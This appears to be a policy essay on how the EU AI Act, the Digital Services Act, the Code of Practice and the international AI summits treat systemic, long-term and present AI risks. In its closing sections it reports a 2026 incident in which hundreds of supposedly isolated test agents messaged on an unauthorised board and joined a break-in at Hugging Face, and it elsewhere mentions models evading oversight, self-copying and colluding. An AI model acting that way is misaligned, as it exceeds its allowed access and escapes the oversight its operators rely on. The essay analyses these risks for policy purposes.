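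In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it without agreeing on how to measure intelligence. It creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact", using criteria that begin with the model's parameters, data and training operations (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of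 General-Purpose AI models*).

The number of operations used to train a model does not show how many people rely on it, or for what. Hacker and colleagues point out that officials could overlook a small system on which critical infrastructure depends, yet label a huge model a systemic risk even though hardly anyone uses it. Developers have also learned to build more capable models with less training, so the Act's training-compute threshold is becoming a weaker guide even to capability.

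The threshold and the definition can also come to classify models differently over time. The threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it, but "most advanced" is a comparison with other models. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition of high-impact capabilities because its rivals improved, even if the same customers still relied on it for the same purposes.

### The Digital Services Act

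The EU already had a law that linked systemic risk to the number of people affected. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, applies its systemic-risk duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It has no general definition of systemic risk. Instead, companies must assess four groups of harm:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
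- threats to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being.

Hacker and colleagues think the older Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. A platform does not need to be technically advanced to fall under it, and nobody has to prove an effect on the EU market. A company must also examine how its recommendation algorithms spread content, so the assessment covers how users and software interact as well as the software itself. However, the law does not define systemic risk, so companies, officials and campaigners can keep disagreeing about what the term covers. Several scholars whom Hacker and colleagues cite worry that governments could exploit this vagueness.

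The law also applies to AI only where a very large platform or search engine uses it. One such case was Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. Assessing both how easily users could make the images and how far they would spread would have required examining Grok and X together.

EU law makes such divided assessments more likely. If a very large platform builds in an AI model and complies with the Digital Services Act, officials presume that it has also met the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, unless significant new risks appear. Hacker and colleagues accept this arrangement only if companies assess the platform and model together, including how AI changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and what new risks the combination creates.

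### How the list of risks changed

Engineers cannot turn the AI Act's definition directly into tests, so the EU had independent experts write a Code of Practice with input from companies, academics and campaigners. Signing it is voluntary, and a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, so the Code's compulsory list of risks binds only the companies that sign.

The experts published three drafts before the final text. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, November 2024) listed six compulsory risks. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) listed only four, and the final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), kept those four.

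| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
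| AI that automates AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Developers must consider it |

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came closest to naming a systems-level risk. It included "single points of failures", which arise when a whole system relies on a few models, but only among additional risks for developers to consider. The final code's appendix on systemic risks has no such entry, although it still mentions risks to critical sectors and infrastructure.

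In the final text, the four compulsory risks are specific cases of five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Loss of control, for example, could threaten both safety and public security. For other risks, Samwald and colleagues set out a procedure in which a developer lists possible risks from the five types, using examples such as discrimination, privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The developer then decides which of them are systemic, and can exclude any that are not specific to high-impact capabilities.

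Developers have much heavier legal duties for loss of control than for discrimination. A developer that thinks its model is very unlikely to escape human control must still write scenarios of how this might happen, evaluate the model and judge whether the risk is acceptable before release. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards and assess it again, and CSET describes this cycle as continuing until every identified risk is acceptable. A developer that finds its newest model no more biased than older ones can stop assessing discrimination after the first stage.

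### What a developer can answer for

The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the third draft. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) complained to the European Commission's vice-president that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Brando Benifei had led the European Parliament's work on the law, and Carme Artigas had represented national governments. They warned that a company could adopt extreme political positions or make election interference easier without having to assess the consequences.

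They argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks developers must assess. In their view, capability helps decide which models are covered, but the developer of any such model must assess every serious risk to the interests that the Act protects. Their best evidence is recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act that mentions discrimination, disinformation and the disruption of critical sectors. However, they quote Article 3(65)'s list of protected interests and leave out the words that limit systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues share this concern about fundamental rights but give an explanation that fits the Act's wording better. They find the fault in the Act itself, because its definition combines what a systemic risk is with which models the rules cover.

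Developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, wanted to shorten the compulsory list further. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face accepted that developers could measure and reduce the risk of cyber offence, but considered the other three categories impossible to assess properly. For biological weapons, it cited a study that found no immediate risk from the language models of the time. It complained that developers could choose their own definitions of "harmful" and "manipulation", and described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

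The point about science fiction has become less convincing. One of the agent incidents that Paliskara and colleagues cite took place at Hugging Face in 2026. It was not an irreversible loss of control, but it makes the category harder to dismiss. Hugging Face's concern about fairness remains more convincing, because a large company can hire a team to produce evaluations that look relevant to a vague risk, while a small developer depends on methods that the research community has agreed on. In comments on the first draft, Hugging Face had also warned that risks with stronger evidence might get too few resources, or that developers might assess them by testing the model without considering how people use it.

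The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how its drafters chose which systemic risks to include. Besides the legal definition and the nature of the harm, they considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether earlier work had shown that it could be assessed, and whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it. The draft adds that in some cases a developer might be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.

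These conditions are reasonable for a document that companies must be able to follow, since a regulator cannot fairly punish a developer for omitting a test that does not exist. They also favour risks that researchers already study and officials already recognise. The federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined rarely mentioned multi-agent risks, and a drafter who relies on existing frameworks will probably reproduce that gap.

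One plausible reason systems-level risks are neglected is that regulation needs an accountable party. A developer can test whether its own model deceives evaluators or helps someone plan a cyberattack, but it cannot learn from the model alone whether most hospitals in a country have come to depend on it. That dependence results from decisions by the hospitals, their software suppliers and rival developers, none of whom caused it alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar "many-hands problem" with agents. One company may develop the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it, and rules that rely on each company disclosing what it knows can leave nobody responsible for the result.

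But this explanation accounts for only some of the changes to the list. Large-scale discrimination came off the compulsory list even though the second draft treated it as assessable and it has an obvious accountable party, since developers can test their models for bias. The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced models is a likelier reason, because evidence on whether bias grows with a model's size is mixed. Loss of control fits that requirement much better, although critics doubt that anyone can measure it.

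Legislators can also make one party accountable for a risk that has several causes. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess their effects on elections, even though politicians, newspapers and voters also affect elections. This works partly because platforms can see what their users share and can change their algorithms. The developer of a downloadable model may not know who uses it, so a duty to look for dependence on the model might have to fall on its users or their regulators.

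### Forty banks and one model

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for deciding when an AI or platform risk is systemic: the scale of the possible damage, collective harm greater than the sum of individual harms, harm that may be irreversible, and complex connections through which failures can spread. They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise.

| Level | How the failure arises | Example |
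|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations adopt a model with the same flaw | A biased model used in both hiring and lending |
| Several models | Models with similar designs or data fail together | Trading models that amplify a market fall |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads or strengthens what a model produces | Grok's sexual images on X |
| Model and institution | An institution builds AI into important decisions | Police patrols that follow biased crime records |

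Suppose 40 banks, each providing 1.5% of a country's business lending and together providing 60%, download the same openly available 8-billion-parameter model. They use it to review customers' accounts and recommend which credit lines to cut. When energy prices jump, the model misclassifies a temporary rise in costs as a sign of bankruptcy and recommends cutting credit to thousands of healthy companies.

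*Scale.* One bank's mistake affects 1.5% of lending. If all 40 follow the model, the mistake affects 60% in the same week.

A bakery that loses its credit at one bank can normally apply to another. When most lenders make the same error, many of those applications also fail, so the total harm is much more than 40 times the harm from one bank's error.

The example only partly meets the criterion of irreversibility. Banks can restore a credit line in days, but many companies that went bankrupt in the meantime will not reopen.

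*Complexity.* Companies without credit stop paying their suppliers. The suppliers' accounts then worsen, and the same model recommends further credit cuts. No bank could predict how far this would go by testing its own copy of the model.

The example is a clear systemic risk under these criteria. It belongs mainly to the single-model level, although it also involves institutions that rely on AI for important decisions. It would also count as systemic under the 2010 financial regulation, and a banking supervisor could ask lenders about the software they share.

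This risk probably would not count as systemic under the AI Act. The model is far below the training threshold and well behind the most advanced models, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, no matter how many companies fail. The Commission could try to designate the model because of its impact, but this might achieve little. If Benifei and colleagues are right, the developer would then have to assess every serious risk to the protected interests. Under the final Code, however, the developer could exclude any risk that did not depend on advanced capabilities, probably including this one.

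Hacker and colleagues would change the Act's definition of systemic risk by removing the restriction to the most advanced models and, eventually, the requirement of an impact on the EU market. Until then, they want official guidance or a new recital to make clear that such an impact includes damage to the rights on which the market is built, as well as economic damage. They also want assessments to cover collective harms such as large-scale discrimination, systematic misinformation and climate effects.

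Which developers have duties would remain a separate question. Legislators could still set a threshold to spare small companies, provide a clear rule or concentrate enforcement where it matters most. They would have to present it as a practical choice, without implying that models below it are harmless.

This would make the law more accurate, but it would not by itself help the bakery. Officials could call the banks' shared model a systemic risk, but its developer would have no new duties if these still applied only above 10²⁵ operations. Someone else, such as the banks or their supervisor, would need a duty to find out how many lenders relied on the model.

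The four criteria are also too easy to satisfy for a legal test. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and find that all three can qualify. They do not say how much harm is enough, or how irreversible it must be. Two regulators could therefore apply the criteria carefully to the same case and disagree, which is close to the vagueness that Hacker and colleagues criticise in existing uses of "systemic risk". The 10²⁵ compute threshold may measure the wrong thing, but regulators can agree on whether a model exceeds it.

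### Enforcement and delay

The rules for general-purpose models started to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

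The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, changed parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but not the rule for classifying models. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's text of 27 July 2026, although the Commission can revise it as technology changes.

The Omnibus delayed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as in courts or in deciding who gets access to education. Gardhouse and colleagues report that companies now have until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 to comply, depending on the type of system. The EU has thus begun to enforce its rules on the most advanced models well before it applies most of its rules on everyday uses. One would expect the reverse order if policy addressed only immediate harms traceable to one product.

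Enforcement will depend on staff as well as legal powers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents requires deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide. Supervisors must also monitor agents after release, because an agent may adapt and act in situations its developer never tested.

### Which risks gained legal force

The EU's experience supports half of the claim that long-term risks gained legal force while systems-level risks lost it. Loss of control clearly gained legal force. It was on every compulsory list, and it covers dangers that depend largely on AI more capable than today's, such as models that replicate or improve themselves. But what the four compulsory risks have in common is that a developer can look for each of them by studying its own model. They do not share a distant time horizon, because cyberattacks and manipulation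 are already possible.

Long-term risks without that feature were covered less fully. The first two drafts listed effects on "human agency" as something developers could consider, which is close to the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The final list of examples omits the phrase. It does include the concentration of power, which only one of the 684 American federal documents covered well. However, a developer can leave that risk out if it decides that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

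Systems-level risks never had much legal force under the Code, so it is wrong to say they lost it. No draft required developers to assess interactions between AI systems as a separate risk. The drafters did give these interactions more attention as possible causes of other harms. The first draft mentioned models that collude, the second added miscoordination and conflict, and Samwald and colleagues kept all three in the final text. A developer that assesses loss of control should therefore consider whether its model might collude with others. But it has no separate duty to assess whether thousands of well-behaved agents could together cause a market crash.

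The third draft made dependence on a shared model harder to detect by dropping the second draft's requirement that developers record how many businesses and people used their models. These records could have helped the Commission designate a widely used model below the threshold. The drafters removed the requirement because the AI Act did not call for it, and because companies that sell access to their models probably keep such records anyway. But the developer of a model that anyone can download may have no such records, and so could not tell the Commission if 40 banks were using it.

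## The international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

The international AI summits are the best-known talks on AI among governments worldwide. Their declarations are not legally binding, but they are good evidence of which dangers had governments' attention, because dozens of governments had to agree on what to put in writing. Long-term risk dominated the first summit in 2023, while systems-level risk never received comparable attention. By February 2026 long-term risk had disappeared from the declaration, although it returned to politics outside the summits that autumn.

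### Four summits

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Main subjects | Misuse and loss of control | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Access, jobs, energy, investment | Access, development, adoption |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Nearly 60 countries, plus organisations | 91 countries and organisations |
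| US, UK and China | All three signed | US and UK signed | China signed | All three signed |

Britain chose a narrow agenda for the first summit. The UK government explained beforehand, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the discussions would focus on two dangers from the most advanced models: misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's policies. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

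The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Bletchley as a conversation about existential risks, though the word "existential" does not appear in the declaration. Participants used it in the discussions, according to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could yet rule one out for future models. It suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some development. The group on AI in society described the threat that existing models pose to democracy and civil rights as existential.

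In Seoul, leaders treated innovation, inclusivity and safety as linked goals. Their ministers nevertheless wrote the summit series' most specific text on dangerous models, which is included in the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They named two sources of severe risk: models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers also wanted to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never agreed to do this before.

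The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued in Paris, does not include the thresholds. Its signatories credited the first two summits with progress on safety, but most of the text is about access, jobs, energy and market concentration. The United States and Britain refused to sign. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, they argued that the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security.

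India organised the fourth summit around seven themes, including skills, science and energy efficiency. In the AI Impact Summit declaration (2026), governments supported sharing AI's benefits more widely, mostly through voluntary platforms and guides. CEPA writes that some 91 countries endorsed it, but IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) includes international organisations in that total.

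### The wording of the declarations

CEPA also found that the Bletchley text repeats "risk" and "safety", while the New Delhi text uses neither word. The counts below confirm this and show a steady decline through the two declarations in between. They include plurals, compounds such as "risk-based" and the names of earlier summits. The Seoul figures cover only the leaders' declaration.

| Word | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
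|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Counting words is a crude method, since governments can discuss danger in other terms. The New Delhi signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI foundational, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) treats this as a sign that safety still played a part. But the signatories named no security threats and only recognised the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation".

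Present harms also disappeared from the New Delhi declaration. The words "bias", "discrimination", "privacy" and "rights" do not appear in it, so its signatories had not simply replaced distant harms with immediate ones. Apart from AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, they named almost no problem that AI itself causes.

The Bletchley signatories worried mainly about models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, which is also the test in the EU's AI Act. They did not discuss the systems-level risks that might arise when many ordinary models interact. The Seoul ministers came slightly closer to doing so when they suggested that a risk assessment might consider "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated".

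The Paris summit paid more attention to systems-level problems than any earlier summit, although it focused the least on safety. A reader who looked only for the words "risk" and "safety" would miss this. Paris covered market concentration, employment and energy use, which all depend on what many companies and people do at once. The American federal documents in MIT's map rarely cover the concentration of power or environmental harm well. The Paris signatories agreed to modest steps, such as a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

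### What companies promised

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA copy). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

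This was a serious promise on paper, but each company set the thresholds for its own models, with advice from its home government and others, and faced no penalty for breaking the promise. The companies also promised to prioritise research on societal risks, but none committed to studying how its models would behave among its competitors' models.

Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that leading developers instead agreed to publish anonymous summaries of how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures for which AI works poorly. These promises would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

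The usage summaries could nevertheless help with slow systems-level risks. A labour ministry could combine summaries from several companies to see which occupations were handing the most work to AI. But it could not find out how many banks relied on the same model unless the companies chose to publish that.

### Why the agenda changed

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, considers the Trump administration the chief cause of the shift, along with international rivalry, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, but under President Trump it refused to sign in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". A year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains the word "voluntary" ten times. Brookings reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House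 science and technology director, told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Any host that wanted an American signature had good reason to avoid wording that resembled regulation.

But the change began too early for Trump to have started it. Leaders at the Seoul summit broadened the agenda in May 2024, almost six months before the American election, and France had changed its position before that. According to Kraus, France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

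Competition for investment therefore explains the start of the shift better than American policy does. This competition was also obvious at the later summits. France came to its summit with a €109 billion commitment, according to CEPA. In New Delhi, India's electronics minister said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years.

The hosts' own priorities also contributed to this shift. India was the first host from the Global South, and Brookings attributes the new focus to a widespread wish to take part in AI and a fear of exclusion. That fear is well founded, since the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

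Doubt about speculative risks probably mattered least. Governments that merely found loss of control far-fetched would have kept the harms they considered real, but the New Delhi signatories also left out discrimination. Such doubt did exist, however. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) reports that participants at a meeting the month before Bletchley warned that focusing on long-term risks might undermine public confidence that anyone was dealing with present ones.

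Four summits with four different hosts are not enough evidence to separate these causes cleanly. The order of events suggests that investment and the hosts' priorities set the direction in which the texts moved, and that American policy then affected how far they moved. The same change appeared outside the summits. In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, asked developers to assess the risk of self-replicating models. Kraus found no mention of "safety" in the group's 2025 AI statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit.

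### Correction or retreat

There is a good case that the later summits corrected an imbalance. About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government, and they mostly discussed models that few of the countries there could build or inspect. A government with no advanced AI industry may have more urgent worries, such as a medical chatbot that works badly in the country's main language or a foreign supplier that could cut off access. The New Delhi promise on languages addresses the chatbot problem, so it is in effect a safety measure, though it isn't called one.

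The second worry is systems-level. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every government and hospital that runs on AI needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button", Nolan reported. Yet the declaration only promotes wider access to AI and, as Nolan observes, avoids the fact that a handful of countries and companies control the computing power, data and expertise behind the leading models.

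The correction also went further than necessary. The Seoul signatories had shown that governments could discuss access and development without leaving out risk, and countries that rely on other people's AI have a particular interest in knowing its dangers. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

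Other critics think the early summits were no better. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argue that societal impact was never truly central at any of the four. They are right about Bletchley, where the British government openly left bias and automation to others and devoted one of eight roundtables to society. Their claim is harder to defend as a description of the Paris text, which listed jobs, energy and market concentration among its priorities.

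The critics' best evidence is the New Delhi summit, which was far more open than Bletchley but gave the public little influence over the agenda. Brookings put attendance at 300,000, and Alanoca and Okolo put it at 600,000. The organisers held the summit over the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day when the heads of large technology companies spoke. The only all-women panel, where speakers raised these objections, took place in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

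### Scientific panels and the UN dialogue

After the summit declarations dropped long-term risk, it kept one secure place in international politics, the International AI Safety Report. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the Bletchley governments had commissioned it as a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second main edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control of the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers.

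The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025: a panel of 40 scientists and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*). None of the three bodies can make rules.

| Body | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Decide what the evidence shows about general-purpose AI | Recommend specific policies |
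| UN scientific panel | Assess existing research in a yearly report and shorter briefs | Prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Let governments and others discuss cooperation and share experience | Bind anyone to what it discusses |

The limits on the experts are deliberate. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* confirms that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel's yearly report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". Rival governments can more easily accept scientists who cannot recommend a ban or a tax, and the scientists' findings are harder to dismiss as politics.

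The limits have a drawback, however. In July 2026 the UN panel described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. Panel members can explain this problem to a government, but they are not allowed to tell it how much evidence should be enough.

A second limit, which matters more for systems-level risk, is that both groups of scientists summarise existing research, so they have less to report where there is little of it. The UN panel's preliminary report covers a wider range of dangers than the Bletchley declaration, including the slow erosion of reliable public information and the use of concentrated AI power to undermine democracy. Its executive summary has one sentence on interactions between AI agents, which states that they may create new risks. The panel plans a comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United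 Nations (2026), and by then it will have more experiments on teams of agents to draw on.

Even this modest arrangement, which gives the panel no authority over AI, met resistance. The Inquirer quoted an American official as saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity when international cooperation is shrinking. Its recurring themes were unequal access, skills and infrastructure, human rights, children, and cooperation, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The agenda brought back the present harms that the New Delhi signatories had omitted, but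 its main concern was the same as theirs.

### The return of catastrophic risk

AI companies and national governments brought catastrophic risk back into policy discussion months before the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

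In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and a waiting period before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The laws would also let governments block risky training. He still opposes a general pause.

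President Trump partly changed his position on AI risk in late 2026. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). But in November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

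The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

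In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reported that Casar also wanted a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban had become law by early December.

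Most of these proposals concern individual models, especially ones more capable than today's. They would restore much of the Bletchley agenda, with far stronger measures than anyone agreed to there. They would do little about a market crash among trading agents that run on existing models, or about 40 banks that share one small model. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit well with this focus on individual models, because hundreds of agents took part together. Politicians could still treat it as one company's failure because OpenAI was running all the agents, but this would be harder if the agents had belonged to a dozen companies.

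The race between developers and between countries was one systems-level risk that returned to the agenda. A joint slowdown and talks between Washington and Beijing both address this race directly.

A joint slowdown could worsen another systems-level risk, the concentration of power, because rivals that agree to hold back may also be protecting their lead. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In September, chatbot subscribers had already sued four AI companies over their leaders' support for a slowdown, which the subscribers called an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). None of the measures proposed that autumn aimed mainly to reduce the concentration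 of power, which the experts in the MIT survey had rated about as severe as the race.

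## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, critics again argued that warnings that AI could end humanity draw attention, money and lawmakers' time away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and false information. If they are right, concern about long-term risk has marginalised work on present harms rather than being marginalised itself. To prove this, critics have to show that present harms would have received more attention without the warnings, not just that extinction receives a lot.

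### The critics' case

*Nature* made the best-known version of the charge in a June 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects to the method behind the warnings. It describes longtermism as the view that improving the far future should be policymakers' absolute priority. Officials who compare costs and benefits normally discount later effects, partly because they may never arrive, but CEPS complains that longtermists set the discount rate at zero. At 3% a year, eight billion deaths two centuries from now count the same as about 22 million today, while at zero they count in full. CEPS argues that without discounting, officials must concentrate on avoiding one worst case and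 can no longer weigh it against education, jobs or other threats to survival, such as pandemics, that AI might help prevent.

Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously. But they argue that talk of superintelligence makes its arrival seem inevitable, so governments ask how to control it and stop asking whether anyone should build it.

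Critics also object to false precision in estimates of extinction risk. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any present harm, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Nobody can run repeated trials to find out which probability is closer, so the ranking of priorities depends on personal guesses that look like measurements. Dignity and basic rights are hard to quantify and tend to be left out of the calculation, even though the ranking looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction.

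Müller and Spielkamp suspect that these calculations favour dangers with short, simple causal chains. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate against a later threat to survival. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI but gets far less attention from longtermists. They admit that showing such a bias would take further research. The path they describe is a systems-level risk, so on this point the critics of extinction warnings agree with the complexity researchers.

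Lastly, they argue that attention to distant risks benefits AI companies. If AI stays under control, safety rules about superintelligence cost the companies nothing, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. Meanwhile, the companies look responsible and face less pressure over present harms. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, the journalist Judd Legum (2026) described his proposals as "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

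### Replies to the critics

Discounting does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction if extinction could come soon. If the 1% chance applies to the next ten years, a 3% annual discount rate reduces 80 million expected deaths to about 60 million. Many recent warnings are about years rather than centuries, so an official who cared only about people alive today could share them. The objection about false precision is stronger, but critics who treat an unknown probability as negligible are also guessing.

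Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument step by step. Its first premise is that talk of extinction raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

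The paper finds only weak evidence that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation than the warnings is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Academics, politicians and campaigners, not only executives, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but it is still fair to ask for causal evidence.

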